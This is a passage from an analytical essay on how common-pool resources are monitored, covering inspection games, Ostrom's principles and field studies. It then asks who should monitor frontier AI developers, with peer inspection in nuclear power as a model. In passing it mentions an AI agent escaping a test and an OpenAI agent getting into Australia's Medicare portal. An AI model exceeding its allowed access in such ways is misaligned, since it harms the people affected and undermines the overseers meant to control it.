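**Accountability.** A community can also reward a guard for watching rather than for catching people. Suppose the users notice when the guard doesn't turn up, and he expects to lose more from dismissal than the 3 he saves by staying at home. He then watches all the time, even if he never catches anyone. With a 50% chance of getting caught, the user would lose an average of 4 by violating, so he stops. An accountable guard could therefore do better than the neighbour, provided the users can tell whether he is watching.

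The game assumes that monitors report everyone they catch, but a guard might take a bribe. A user who is caught is better off by 10 if the guard keeps quiet, because he keeps his gain of 1 and avoids the fine of 9. If the guard earns only 2 for reporting him, a bribe of 5 leaves both of them better off. Users who lose water because of such bribes have a strong reason to watch for them, and they can dismiss the guard.

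The game also leaves out shame, friendship and the possibility that people obey because they think the rules are fair. It is therefore more useful for explaining why a monitor might stop watching than for predicting how many people will steal.

### When users are poor monitors

Users who monitor one another face the same temptations as the users they monitor. During a severe drought in the Japanese village of Shiwa, even the guards were tempted to break the dikes and take water for their own fields. All the adult men patrolled the dikes together every night until the emergency was over so that they could also watch one another.

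Sympathy can also keep monitors quiet. In another Japanese village during the depression of the 1930s, almost everybody was secretly taking wood from the commons, and almost everybody knew it. Inspectors who saw violations said nothing because they felt sorry for the offenders and thought the problem would be temporary. The commons survived, and strict enforcement might have caused more hardship than it prevented. But an outsider who relied on the inspectors' reports would not have known about the violations.

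Users may also have trouble punishing rule-breakers. FAO's *The rationale and characteristics of sanction systems* explains that they have few punishments available if they can respond only by changing their own use of the resource. A fisher who overfishes in retaliation also harms everyone who has kept to the rules. Fines and confiscation avoid this problem, but someone must have the authority to impose them.

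In *Guards vs Vigilantes*, Breen and Tavoni used a mathematical model to compare users who punish one another with guards whom the users fund through a tax. In the model, guards could prevent overuse under a wider range of conditions, but they could also sustain a situation in which every user overexploits the resource and accepts a punishment too small to deter anyone.

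## Evidence on local and outside monitors

Models can't show whether users or guards monitor better in practice. Other researchers have compared successful communities with failed ones, studied forests in many countries, and run field experiments that gave more monitoring to villages chosen by lottery.

### The monitoring principle in 77 cases

Cox and colleagues took 77 cases from the more detailed of the 91 studies they reviewed. For each case they recorded whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term or clearly failed, and whether it followed each of Ostrom's principles. They left an entry blank if they had too little information, so the figures for the two parts of the monitoring principle come from different but overlapping sets of cases.

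| Condition | Cases | Successful cases | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitors present | 42 | 32 | 76% |
| No monitors | 21 | 3 | 14% |
| Monitors are users or accountable to users | 28 | 27 | 96% |
| Monitors are neither | 10 | 2 | 20% |

Communities with monitors succeeded about five times as often as communities without them. Those whose monitors were users or answered to users almost always succeeded. No other principle, or part of one, was as strongly associated with success.

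But only ten cases lacked accountable monitors, and some of those may have had no monitors at all, since a village where nobody monitors could also fall into the bottom row. Cox and colleagues don't compare accountable and unaccountable monitors among the cases that definitely had monitors. If seven of the ten had none, for example, that comparison would depend on just three cases of unaccountable monitors.

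Researchers who describe a village's monitors usually already know whether its forest or canal has survived, which could influence what they write. Many also knew Ostrom's theory, since 60 of the 91 studies tested her principles explicitly. Those studies were no more favourable to the principles than the other 31, which is somewhat reassuring. Villagers who can dismiss a bad guard may also be good at settling disputes and sharing costs. Cox and colleagues analysed each principle separately, so they couldn't tell which of these abilities explained a village's success.

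The comparison of two Nepalese forests has the same weakness. In the forest where local authorities paid the guards, the municipality had also banned all harvesting, including the fallen twigs and leaf litter that villagers had traditionally collected for firewood and animal bedding. Villagers might have ignored this ban no matter who paid the guards.

### Forests with and without patrols

The International Forestry Resources and Institutions programme, which Ostrom helped to found, collects the same kinds of data on forests and their users in many countries, so researchers can make larger comparisons. *The importance of rule enforcement to local level forest management* used the programme's data on 172 user groups to test the hypothesis that a group can't manage a resource successfully unless it regularly monitors compliance with its rules and punishes people who break them.

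*Local Enforcement and Better Forests* (Gibson, Williams and Ostrom, 2005) studied 178 groups and found that those that enforced their rules regularly tended to have forests in better condition. This held whether or not the group was formally organised, depended heavily on the forest or had strong social ties.

The hypothesis that success requires enforcement is probably too strong, since three of the successful communities in Cox and colleagues' review had no monitors. Gibson and colleagues also relied on users' own assessments of their forests, and people who patrol a forest may overrate its condition. More importantly, they compared groups that enforced their rules regularly with groups that did so less often, rather than local patrols with government rangers. Their result is therefore evidence for monitoring, but not for local monitors in particular.

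Coleman and Steed (2009), in *Monitoring and sanctioning in the commons*, used data on 100 forests in 14 countries from the same programme to estimate separately what makes local people and government agents monitor and punish violations. Having the right to harvest part of the forest was an important factor for local people. The number of aid agencies and non-governmental organisations involved was important for outside monitoring.

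This fits the inspection game, in which nobody monitors without a reward. A villager with no right to the wood gains little by protecting it. However, governments may prefer to give harvesting rights to communities that already guard their forests, so the monitoring may have led to the rights. Coleman and Steed's results are also about who monitors, and a forest with more monitors isn't necessarily in better condition.

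Some groups patrol much more than others even when they have similar rights. *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management* (Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld, 2010) studied 49 groups of forest users in Ethiopia. Members played a game in which they decided how much money to put into a shared pot, depending on what another player contributed. The game identified conditional cooperators, who contribute more when the other player does. Members also reported in a survey how much time they spent on patrol, which they could have spent on their own farms.

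Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators managed their forests more successfully. Patrols seem to have been one of the main ways these members got others to cooperate. This supports Ostrom's view that many users will obey the rules if they can check that others do too. But conditional cooperators may also cut fewer trees themselves, so patrols may not explain all of the groups' success. Users may also have learned that cooperation is worthwhile from seeing their forest thrive.

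### When users hire guards

Like Valencia's farmers, forest users can pay someone else to patrol. In *Group Size and Collective Action*, Arun Agrawal and Sanjeev Goyal (2001) developed a model of which communities hire guards and tested it on 28 communities in the Kumaon Himalaya, in northern India, that were trying to protect their forests from illegal cutting. Medium-sized communities were more likely to hire guards than small or large ones.

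Small communities struggle because they can't hire a fraction of a guard. If a guard costs 600 a year and each household can spare 20, a village of 15 households raises only 300, half of what it needs, while a village of 60 raises 1,200, enough for two guards. In a very large community, money is in principle less of a problem, but collecting everyone's share and keeping people out of the forest are harder.

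The guards Agrawal and Goyal studied were third parties in the sense that they were paid to watch the forest. Such a guard may live in the village, and he answers to the people who hire him, so he fits Ostrom's principle even if he never uses the forest. Users often pay for guards, which suggests that they don't always consider themselves the best people to do the watching. But 28 communities is a small sample, and the fact that a community hires a guard doesn't show that he protects the trees.

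Cox and colleagues cite several studies on that second question. Agrawal and Yadama (1997), also working in Kumaon, found that the more months a community employed a guard, the better the condition of its forest. Bardhan (2000) studied 48 irrigation systems and found more cooperation in those with a guard. But Agrawal and Chhatre (2006) examined 95 community forests in India and found that those with guards were in worse condition than those without.

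### Why forests can affect monitoring

Agrawal and Chhatre thought that villagers were more likely to hire guards and impose fines when their forest was already in poor condition, so they didn't conclude that guards harm forests. Guards could improve every forest they protect and still work mostly in forests in poor condition, just as hospital patients are less healthy than other people even if their treatment works.

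Good forests can also lead to monitoring, because people have more reason to guard valuable timber than a bare hillside. Suppose there are 100 villages, and the soil alone decides that 50 have good forests and 50 have poor ones. If 60% of the villages with good forests patrol them, compared with 20% of the others, then 30 of the 40 patrolled forests (75%) will be good, compared with 20 of the 60 unpatrolled forests (33%). The patrols would look very effective even though they had no effect on the forests.

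Studying how forests change gives researchers some protection against this mistake, because a forest's condition partly reflects what happened long before the current patrols began, while its regeneration is more recent. Chhatre and Agrawal (2008), in *Forest commons and local enforcement*, used data from nine countries and found that forests with more local enforcement were more likely to regenerate. This held after they controlled for the size of the forest and the user group, how much people depended on the forest for subsistence, its commercial importance, and collective work to improve it. But villagers may also start patrolling because they see young trees coming up.

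The forest studies therefore can't establish how much of the association comes from monitoring. Several of them also use data from the same research programme, so they aren't fully independent. Researchers can avoid the problem of forests affecting monitoring by randomly choosing which communities get monitors.

### Six trials of community monitoring

*Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts* (Slough, Rubenson and colleagues, 2021) reports similar experiments on community monitoring in six countries. Purohit's summary for EGAP, the research network that coordinated the trials, gives the number of communities in each.

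| Country | Resource | Main threat | Communities with monitoring | Communities without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brazil | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 80 | 40 |
| China | Urban surface water | Pollution from individuals and industry | 80 | 80 |
| Costa Rica | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 81 | 80 |
| Liberia | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 | 60 |
| Peru | Forest | Extraction by outsiders | 39 | 37 |
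| Uganda | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 | 50 |

In each country, the researchers and their partners (mostly non-governmental organisations) recruited local people as monitors, trained them and paid them to report every month or quarter for at least a year. They shared the reports with residents through fliers, posters or meetings. In every country except China, they also held community workshops to introduce the programme. The researchers then measured the resource itself, for example by forest loss, pollutants in the water or how much electricity wells used.

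Across all six trials combined, monitoring reduced use or degradation of the resource by a modest but statistically significant amount. The effect was largest where the resource was most threatened, as one would expect, since monitors can't prevent much overuse where there is little. Residents were also more satisfied with the resource and knew more about it.

In five of the six countries, at least 80% of the communities assigned to monitoring carried it out in every quarter. Uptake was much lower in Brazil and fell as the year went on. According to Purohit, the local partners had a weaker presence there, and the instruments for measuring water levels didn't work in every community. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* adds that communities were less likely to monitor if their leaders or residents had trouble coordinating.

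Monitoring also made residents in Liberia more willing to contribute to protecting the resource and more opposed to harmful behaviour, but it made residents in Peru less so. Slough and colleagues attribute the contrast to differences in how communities already managed their forests. It may also matter that Peru's main threat came from outsiders, whom a village monitor can see but may have no power to stop.

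These trials are much better evidence than the forest surveys that monitoring itself has an effect. They also show that communities can benefit from monitoring even if someone else proposed it, whereas Ostrom's communities had mostly developed it themselves. But outside organisations set up and paid for the programmes, and a year is too short to tell whether residents would keep monitoring without that support. The comparison communities got no additional monitors, so we can't tell from these trials whether government inspectors would have done better or worse than residents.

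A community can also improve its management without improving the resource. *Cooperation of the commons* (2021) reports on a randomised four-year programme in Namibia that helped communities manage their grazing land and cattle. Eight of 13 social and behavioural outcomes showed large, lasting improvements. But the health of the land, the productivity of the cattle and household finances stayed the same or got worse, possibly because communities couldn't control grazing.

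### Auditors and villagers on Indonesian roads

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) reports the best-known experiment that tested outside and local monitoring side by side. It covered 608 villages in East and Central Java that were about to surface a dirt road with public money. The monitors had to catch officials stealing from the project. In each village, an elected team bought the materials and hired the workers, and could steal by inflating prices, quantities or wages.

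Before construction began, Olken told some villages that the government's audit agency would definitely audit them, while other villages had only about a 4% chance of an audit. Separately, he tried to increase local monitoring at the meetings where the team explained its spending. An average village had about 2,500 adults, but usually only 30 to 50 people attended, mostly from the village elite. In some villages, Olken had hundreds of invitations distributed. In others, the invitations came with anonymous comment forms, and the responses were summarised at the meeting.

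To find out how much money was missing, engineers dug samples from the finished roads and estimated the quantity of materials used. Olken's team also asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. The team then compared the estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent, allowing for the materials that even honest builders lose, which it had estimated by building several test roads.

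The promise of an audit reduced missing spending from roughly 28% to 20%. Invitations raised attendance by about 40%, but neither the invitations nor the comment forms had a statistically significant effect on total missing spending.

Local monitoring worked better for wages than that average suggests. The invitations substantially reduced the amount missing from wages but had no effect on materials, which made up about three-quarters of spending. Olken attributes the difference to villagers' strong personal reason to check wages. A man who worked on the road knows what he earned and loses money if an official keeps part of it. But missing gravel does only a little harm to each person who uses the road, so each villager can leave the checking to others. Villagers may also have found it harder to tell how much gravel was in the road than how much they had been paid.

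The comment forms sometimes reduced missing spending, but only where schools distributed all of them. When the village government was involved, local elites could direct the forms to their supporters. Local monitors can therefore fail because the people they are supposed to watch have some control over who gets to complain.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the villagers. Olken made an audit almost certain, while a 40% rise in attendance would have added only 12 to 20 people to a typical meeting. The villages without invitations already held these meetings, so the experiment tested the effect of additional participation and provides no evidence of what would have happened with no local monitoring.

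The audits also depended partly on the villagers. Auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting, and prosecutions were rare, so officials may have feared their neighbours' reactions more than a court. Most findings were of faulty procedures, not proven theft, which may help explain why almost 20% of spending was still missing. Officials also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives when they expected an audit, so some may have replaced theft with favouritism.

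Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in a working paper also called *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the experiment and found that local participation had a large effect in villages without a guaranteed audit but none in audited villages. Residents of audited villages were less likely to attend meetings, speak at them or raise problems, perhaps because they thought the auditors would deal with any problems. Of the 401 villages with extra participation, 190 also had an audit, so averaging across all 401 would understate the effect in unaudited villages by nearly half.

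This result needs confirmation, because dividing an experiment into subgroups afterwards gives researchers more chances to find a pattern that is only luck. If it is right, outside and local monitors can partly replace each other, and adding one may make the other less active. Using both would then achieve less than the sum of what each achieves alone.

### Separating who monitors from whether anyone does

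Local monitors seem to do best when they can see a violation themselves and lose something because of it, as when checking wages in Java or watching the farmer ahead in an irrigation queue. Coleman and Steed's finding on harvesting rights suggests that people also need a share of the benefits before they will monitor.

Outsiders did better at checking the overall spending on the Javanese roads, probably because this required auditors to inspect financial records and no single villager had much reason to check the materials. The outsiders were also harder for village officials to influence than the local meetings were. But outsiders are not always harder to influence. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors became much more accurate after factories stopped choosing and paying them.

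The evidence is less clear on who should monitor the resource itself. Brazilian villagers had trouble measuring groundwater, which suggests that experts should do it. But Cox and colleagues cite a comparison of three groundwater irrigation systems in which users who helped monitor the water shared more information and were better prepared than users who relied on several outside authorities. Their revised version of the principles requires only that monitors of the resource be accountable to the users, so the monitors could be hired experts.

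The evidence that monitoring helps is considerably better than the evidence that local people should do it. Gibson and colleagues compared more monitoring with less, and Slough and colleagues compared local monitors with no additional monitors. Of the larger studies, only Cox and colleagues' review and Olken's experiment come close to comparing different kinds of monitor, but the review has very few cases without accountable monitors, and the experiment compared a near-certain audit with a modest increase in participation.

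A fairer test would randomly assign some villages local guards and others outside guards, with the same pay, training and hours, and leave a third group without guards. Within each group that had guards, a second lottery could decide whether the villagers or a distant agency had the power to dismiss them. Researchers could then separate the effect of a guard's local knowledge from the effect of his accountability to the villagers, which occurred together in most of Ostrom's cases.

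## Whether findings on shared resources apply to AI developers

AI developers have no canal or pasture in common, but they may share something less tangible that one careless company could damage for all of them. If so, research on villages might help to decide who should monitor the companies. The argument would go like this:

1. Shared resources that last tend to have monitors who use the resource or answer to its users.
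2. These monitors do well because they know local conditions, can watch cheaply, lose something when others break the rules, or can lose their jobs for neglecting their duties.
3. AI developers also draw on something shared, and one developer's use of it leaves less for the others.
4. The people who use this shared thing have the same advantages as irrigators and villagers.
5. Therefore AI developers' monitors should be users of it, or answer to the users.

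The first step describes Ostrom's cases accurately, but the field studies don't establish whether user monitoring made them last. The reasons in the second step therefore matter more for AI than the pattern in the first. The frontier AI industry is too new to have a long record, so the only way to predict whether user monitoring would work there is to ask whether the same reasons apply.

### What earlier writers treated as shared

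Several writers have applied theories of shared resources to AI, but mainly to the inputs to models. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) proposes treating data, computing power, models, knowledge and energy as commons. The article uses Ostrom's eight principles to classify arrangements such as data cooperatives and public supercomputers, which it presents as a neglected alternative to private ownership and state regulation. Monitoring in this scheme means auditing where data came from, how models behave, and how much computing power and energy they use.

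In a commons, most of the people affected by the rules can help change them, while in a firm the owners set the rules. Garrido-Merchán considers this the sharpest difference between the two. By this test OpenAI and Anthropic are not commons, and Garrido-Merchán does not claim that frontier developers already work like irrigation communities.

Other work focuses on training data. *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (2023) lists wikis, openly licensed images and public code among the shared resources that AI companies could damage. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025) criticizes developers for treating such material as if they could exploit it forever at no cost. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a public trust to control access to training data, because the people who produced the data have little say over AI and the public has no effective remedy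 for the harm AI does.

Google can still copy an encyclopedia article after OpenAI has copied it. Garrido-Merchán accepts this, but points out that somebody has to host, document and maintain the data, and that heavy use can exhaust the capacity of those who do. This is a good reason to make developers contribute to the upkeep. But the argument doesn't help much with choosing a monitor, since a volunteer who writes encyclopedia articles is no better placed than anyone else to notice that an AI agent has escaped from a test.

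Two other works are more general. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) interprets Ostrom's principles, including monitors who answer to users, as ways to discourage destructive competition within a group while leaving room for experiments. In *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, Hausenloy and Dennis (2023) treat the governance of large general-purpose models as a matter of avoiding an "AI Tragedy of the Commons".

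*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) addresses a question closer to AI safety. It models AI researchers who each decide whether to follow ethical guidelines, and who must give something up to do so. If too few members of a group follow the guidelines, everyone in the group may lose part of what they have. In the model, researchers were most likely to follow the guidelines in small groups where doing so took little sacrifice and people thought failure was dangerous.

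This may be encouraging for frontier AI, which only a handful of companies are developing. But LaCroix and Mohseni assumed that anyone who promises to cooperate does so, which leaves nothing for a monitor to check. They also warned that conclusions about other social dilemmas, such as disputes over water, may not fully apply to AI.

### What one developer could use up

The argument works only if developers share something that one of them can deplete. Three plausible candidates are public trust, society's tolerance of accidents, and a common margin of safety.

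**Public trust.** Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that frontier developers share a reputation, as nuclear companies do. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the public and regulators turned against the whole American nuclear industry, including companies that had done nothing wrong. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, expects an "AI Three Mile Island" to do similar damage. A developer that spent too little on safety would keep the savings, but an accident would also hurt its competitors.

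A company can also gain when the public stops trusting a competitor, since customers who blame only OpenAI for an incident may switch to Anthropic. Herders who share a pasture all lose when one of them ruins it. Trust is therefore a shared resource only to the extent that people judge AI companies as a group. Unlike grass, it may also grow with use, because each safe product gives people another reason to trust the next one.

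**Tolerance of accidents** is the amount of damage that the public and governments will accept before they restrict the whole industry. It fits the definition of a common-pool resource better than trust does. Suppose a government would shut down all large training runs after a third serious accident. If one company caused the first two, one more accident anywhere would shut down its competitors' runs too, however much customers preferred them. The limit isn't known in advance and can change. The Fukushima accident in Japan helped campaigns against nuclear power succeed in Germany and Switzerland, where no such accident had happened.

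A company can preserve both trust and tolerance by hiding an accident, at least for a while, whereas a farmer can't restore the water in a canal by hiding the fact that he took it. Trout describes how the owner of Three Mile Island sued the manufacturer of its reactors, and the case began to expose damning information about both companies. Other nuclear plant owners pressured the two companies to avoid more bad publicity, and they abruptly settled out of court. The other owners were protecting a resource they all shared by keeping the public ignorant.

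The margin of safety is the gap between the danger that AI systems create and the danger that society can handle. It depends partly on how well other organisations secure their computers and how much time people have to check one generation of models before the next arrives. Hiding an accident does not restore the margin, and may prevent others from fixing the weakness that caused the accident.

These findings are hard to apply to AI developers because one company's use of the margin leaves less for the others only if they try to keep the total risk the same. Suppose six developers each have an independent 1% chance per year of causing a disaster, so that the chance of at least one disaster is about 5.9%. If one of them raises its own risk to 3%, the other five would have to cut theirs to about 0.6% each to keep the total the same, but nothing makes them do so. Downstream farmers go without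 water when a farmer upstream takes too much, but the competitors of a reckless developer can carry on as before or take more risk themselves, and the total risk rises.

| Candidate | Does one developer's use leave less for others? | Who loses when it runs out? | Does hiding an accident protect it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public trust | Yes, if people judge the companies as a group | Mainly developers | Yes, until the truth comes out |
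| Tolerance of accidents | Yes, if governments would restrict the whole industry | Mainly developers | Yes, until the truth comes out |
| Margin of safety | Only if somebody limits the total risk | Mainly people outside the companies | No |

Developers therefore share some resources, but the two that best fit Ostrom's definition are not the ones the public most needs monitors to protect. A monitor could protect the industry's reputation by helping to conceal an incident.

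### Who the resource users would be

The developers are the users if the shared resource is trust or tolerance, but if it is the margin of safety, developers draw on it and everyone else depends on it. The table compares five possible monitors with a farmer waiting for his turn at a canal. Its entries are rough judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections.

| Monitor | Local knowledge | Cost of monitoring | Loss if a developer is reckless | Who can reward or dismiss the monitor |
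| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Farmer at the canal | High | Very low | His own water, immediately | Other farmers, who need the water too |
| Employee | High on her own project, patchy elsewhere | Low to notice a problem, possibly high to report it | Little more than anyone else's | Her managers |
| Rival developer | High on the technology, low on the other company | High without access | Shared reputation, perhaps offset by new customers | Its own owners |
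| Affected public | Low | High | Potentially very large, but uncertain | Nobody |
| Government | Usually low, apart from classified expertise | Moderate if the law grants access | Political blame | Voters in one country |
| Embedded assessor | Moderate, and growing with time | Moderate, but somebody must pay | Some reputation | The developer and the assessor's funders |

Nobody in the table has all the farmer's advantages. At an AI company, employees have the knowledge, the public would suffer most of the damage, and managers decide who keeps their job.

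Employees most resemble the farmer because they are already on site. They would also suffer in a catastrophe, but no more than their neighbours who work elsewhere. The farmer's stake in the water encourages him to speak up, whereas any shares an employee owns could discourage her from reporting.

The inspection game shows how fragile an employee's monitoring can be. Suppose she loses 1 unit of payoff by following up a suspicion, and she recognises a violation 80% of the time. Looking is worthwhile only if she gains more than 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, from each catch. If protecting the public is worth 5 to her and she expects no retaliation, violations settle at 25%. But if she thinks a report brings a 40% chance of losing her job, a loss she values at 10, her average gain from a catch falls to 1. That is below 1.25, so she stops looking, and if nobody else is watching, the violator has no reason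 to stop. The October dismissals at OpenAI could make employees fear retaliation enough to stop looking.

Rival developers understand the technology as well as anyone and have some reason to want one another to be careful. Trout gives a reason for them to check each other even if they all mean well. Suppose six developers each have a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous type of model is safe to release. If each can release it without consulting the others, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 26%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Developers could reduce this risk by sharing evidence and letting others object before a release.

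An embedded assessor is not really a resource user and has to acquire local knowledge gradually. But Ostrom's principle also allows hired guards, provided they are accountable to the users. Assessors could qualify in the same way if the right people could dismiss them.

### The people who cause the damage and the people who suffer it

The most serious objection to applying findings on shared resources to AI developers is that frontier developers who take too much risk mainly endanger people who don't work for them, own them or compete with them. A herder who overgrazes the village pasture leaves his own cows hungry as well as his neighbours'.

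LaCroix and Mohseni's model can be used to quantify the difference. A member whose cooperation would prevent failure gains by cooperating as long as the cost is less than the chance of a loss multiplied by its size. Suppose failure brings a 50% chance of disaster, and a disaster would destroy 40% of a company's value. The company then gains by spending up to 20% of its value on precautions. A disaster that was equally bad for the world but mostly harmed outsiders might destroy only 4% of the company's value, in which case the company gains by spending up to 2%.

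AI risk is more like pollution than overgrazing, because developers add to a shared burden instead of taking from a shared stock. Zhou and Ianchenko (2026) call such burdens negative commons in *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles*. They examined electronic waste and the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used free operating system, and found that Ostrom's principles tend to appear where people manage these burdens successfully.

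In the Linux kernel, the shared burden is faulty code. Experienced contributors called maintainers check each proposed change to their part of the kernel and can reject it. In 2021, Linux's leaders banned everyone with a University of Minnesota email address from contributing after researchers there deliberately submitted bugs. Many people who work on Linux presumably also use it, so faulty code hurts some of the people responsible for keeping it out.

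Electronic waste is a closer match for AI. It typically flows from richer countries to poorer ones, where workers burn cables for copper and use acid to extract gold. The companies and consumers who discard computers rarely breathe the smoke. A 1989 treaty, ratified by 191 nations, restricts the trade, yet informal recyclers still handle a large share of the world's electronic waste. Two cases can't establish why Linux has done better, but they are consistent with the suspicion that a group polices itself more readily when its own members suffer the harm.

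Making monitors accountable to developers could therefore have the opposite effect from making guards accountable to farmers. Monitors in both Valencia and Gujarat answered to the people they watched, but Valencia's farmers go short of water if they keep a lazy guard, whereas Gujarat's factories gained by hiring a lenient auditor.

Ostrom's principle only makes sense when the people who control the monitor are worse off if she misses something. A developer that relied on it to justify choosing its own assessors would resemble the Gujarat plants that chose their own pollution auditors more than the Valencia farmers whose guards protected their shared water.

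### Peer inspection in nuclear power

The American nuclear industry is a partial counterexample, because it set up a monitor that answers to the companies it inspects and has often been strict with them. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) began work in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* was the first in-depth account of how safety in the industry changed after the accident, including the surprising success of self-regulation.

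The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies after the 2010 spill in the Gulf of Mexico. INPO then inspected every American nuclear site once every two years. Each team had about 20 members. A third were permanent inspectors, another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that inspection only. The team analysed the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site, and took another week or two to review its findings.

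Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 nuclear utilities and told them each plant's grade, from 1 (the best) to 5. The chief executive of a plant with a 4 had to explain the result to the others at the meeting. A 5 would trigger a shutdown, but INPO hadn't given one since the late 1980s. The utilities' mutual insurer could also see the grades, and it charged plants with better grades lower premiums.

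INPO showed its influence at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. Its inspectors began reporting serious problems there in December 1984, and found staff asleep on the job. When the owner, Philadelphia Electric, didn't respond adequately, INPO arranged more inspections and sent increasingly critical letters. Its concerns prompted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to shut the plant. A panel that INPO convened then condemned the owner's restart plan, and several executives lost their jobs in 1988. Trout says that INPO brought down the chief executive and chief operating officer of a plant owner, apparently Philadelphia Electric, by leaking damning information to the regulator.

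Peach Bottom shows that an industry's own monitor can be candid about a powerful member. But it took more than three years, and INPO needed a regulator that could close the plant. Bill Reilly, who co-chaired the oil spill commission, wanted any similar body for drilling to be "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority", according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010). His commission cited a 2004 programme in which America's financial regulator let large investment banks volunteer to assess their own risks. The regulator's chairman ended it four years later and called it "fundamentally flawed".

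INPO scores well on coverage and detection. Its visiting engineers run similar plants, so they know which shortcuts to look for. It has also become faster because it now combines visits with continuous monitoring of plant data, from the performance of individual components to the number of recent events, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). Its candour varies by audience: it tells chief executives the grades and warns the regulator about serious problems, but it doesn't tell the public, and it removes the plant's name when it shares lessons with the rest of the industry.

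It is hard to say how much safer INPO has made nuclear plants. Emergency shutdowns became much less frequent in the decades after it started, but utilities were also gaining experience, and all of them joined INPO, so there is no comparison group. The corrosion at Davis-Besse developed when INPO was already well established. Some critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, have questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

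#### Whether AI developers could copy it

Researchers who compare AI with nuclear power are often hopeful about borrowing the nuclear industry's domestic safety rules, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). Frontier developers meet some of the conditions that made INPO possible. There are only a few of them, they have plenty of money, and each could suffer from another's accident. OpenAI and Anthropic have already tested each other's public models.

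AI developers also compete much more fiercely than the utilities did. In 1979 most American electric utilities had local monopolies, so a visiting engineer could learn a lot about another company's plant without taking its customers. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inspecting Anthropic's training runs could learn things worth billions of dollars. The National Commission expected oil companies to worry about trade secrets and competition law for similar reasons. It also pointed out that nuclear plants used a small number of known designs. AI developers, by contrast, change their systems constantly. An INPO for AI might need permanent inspectors who could not soon return to a developer, but these inspectors would gradually lose the current experience that makes peer inspectors useful.

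Developers also lack a regulator like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. If an AI version of INPO found the equivalent of operators asleep at the controls, it could tell the other chief executives, but it couldn't count on anyone to shut the developer down. Trout thinks the Frontier Model Forum might be the beginning of a similar body but is still very far from being one. Trout would prefer to require developers to buy insurance against catastrophes, ideally from a mutual insurer they own together. The insurer could inspect them and charge reckless members more.

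Even in nuclear power, the arrangement may be weakening. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) found that only one of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Newcomers haven't seen the benefits of membership and may regard it as red tape, though several said they might join later. New AI developers could also decide that membership isn't worthwhile, and one that didn't join could still ruin the reputation of those that did.

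Camacho also reports that the regulator's chair, Ho Nieh, considers INPO "way more intrusive" than his own agency. Nieh has defended plans to cut government inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. If the regulator withdraws because the industry polices itself well, it may remove one of the reasons the industry does so. Something similar may have happened in the Indonesian road experiment, where villagers seemed to become less active because auditors were coming.

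### Making monitors answer to those at risk

The obvious answer to the problem of capture is that AI monitors should be accountable to the people who bear the risk. Ostrom did not need to distinguish these people from the resource users, because they were largely the same in the villages she studied. Where the two groups differ, the reasons behind her principle support accountability to the people at risk, because they are the ones with a motive to dismiss a monitor who ignores violations.

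Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues take a similar view in *Who Can Say No?* (2026), without relying on Ostrom. They want outside checkers whom the company neither pays nor controls, even if the checkers work in its building. They also argue that a person in control of AI must have something to lose by failing to act. They point out that at most AI companies, an outsider can ask questions, warn people or publish, but can't stop anything. A monitor who could only write reports would be much weaker than a Valencian syndic, even if she were perfectly accountable to the public.

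**The public is too large to supervise assessors directly, but it can delegate the job.** Each person would gain very little by studying an assessor's work, so almost everyone would leave it to others, as Javanese villagers seem to have done with checking for missing gravel. Farmers in Valencia elect a syndic to run the canal so that they don't all have to. Governments are the obvious delegates for AI, although they may favour a national champion.

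**The public can't easily tell whether a monitor is doing her job.** The threat of dismissal makes a guard work hard only if the users of a shared resource notice when he stays at home. Someone reading a heavily redacted report can't easily tell a thorough assessor from a lazy one. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies publish a few simple facts, such as how many decisions were challenged, how many changed as a result and how long the checking took. These numbers would help, but companies could inflate them with trivial challenges. The public would have better evidence if an independent body rechecked some of the assessor's work, as the colleges did in Gujarat.

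The people at risk live everywhere. Australians had no vote over the American officials who might have supervised OpenAI before its agent got into Australia's Medicare portal, and an American regulator might reasonably put American interests first. International inspections are possible in principle. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites under a 1987 agreement. But each government had sites the other wanted to inspect, whereas most countries have no frontier developer to offer in exchange.

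**The people at risk disagree about how much risk to accept.** Some would accept considerable danger for faster medical progress, and others would accept almost none. Irrigators who share a canal also have conflicts, but they all want it to keep flowing. A monitor answerable to a majority might be pressured to approve a popular product that endangered a minority. This is a reason to settle the rules first, for example through legislation, and to judge the monitor only on whether she detects and reports violations.

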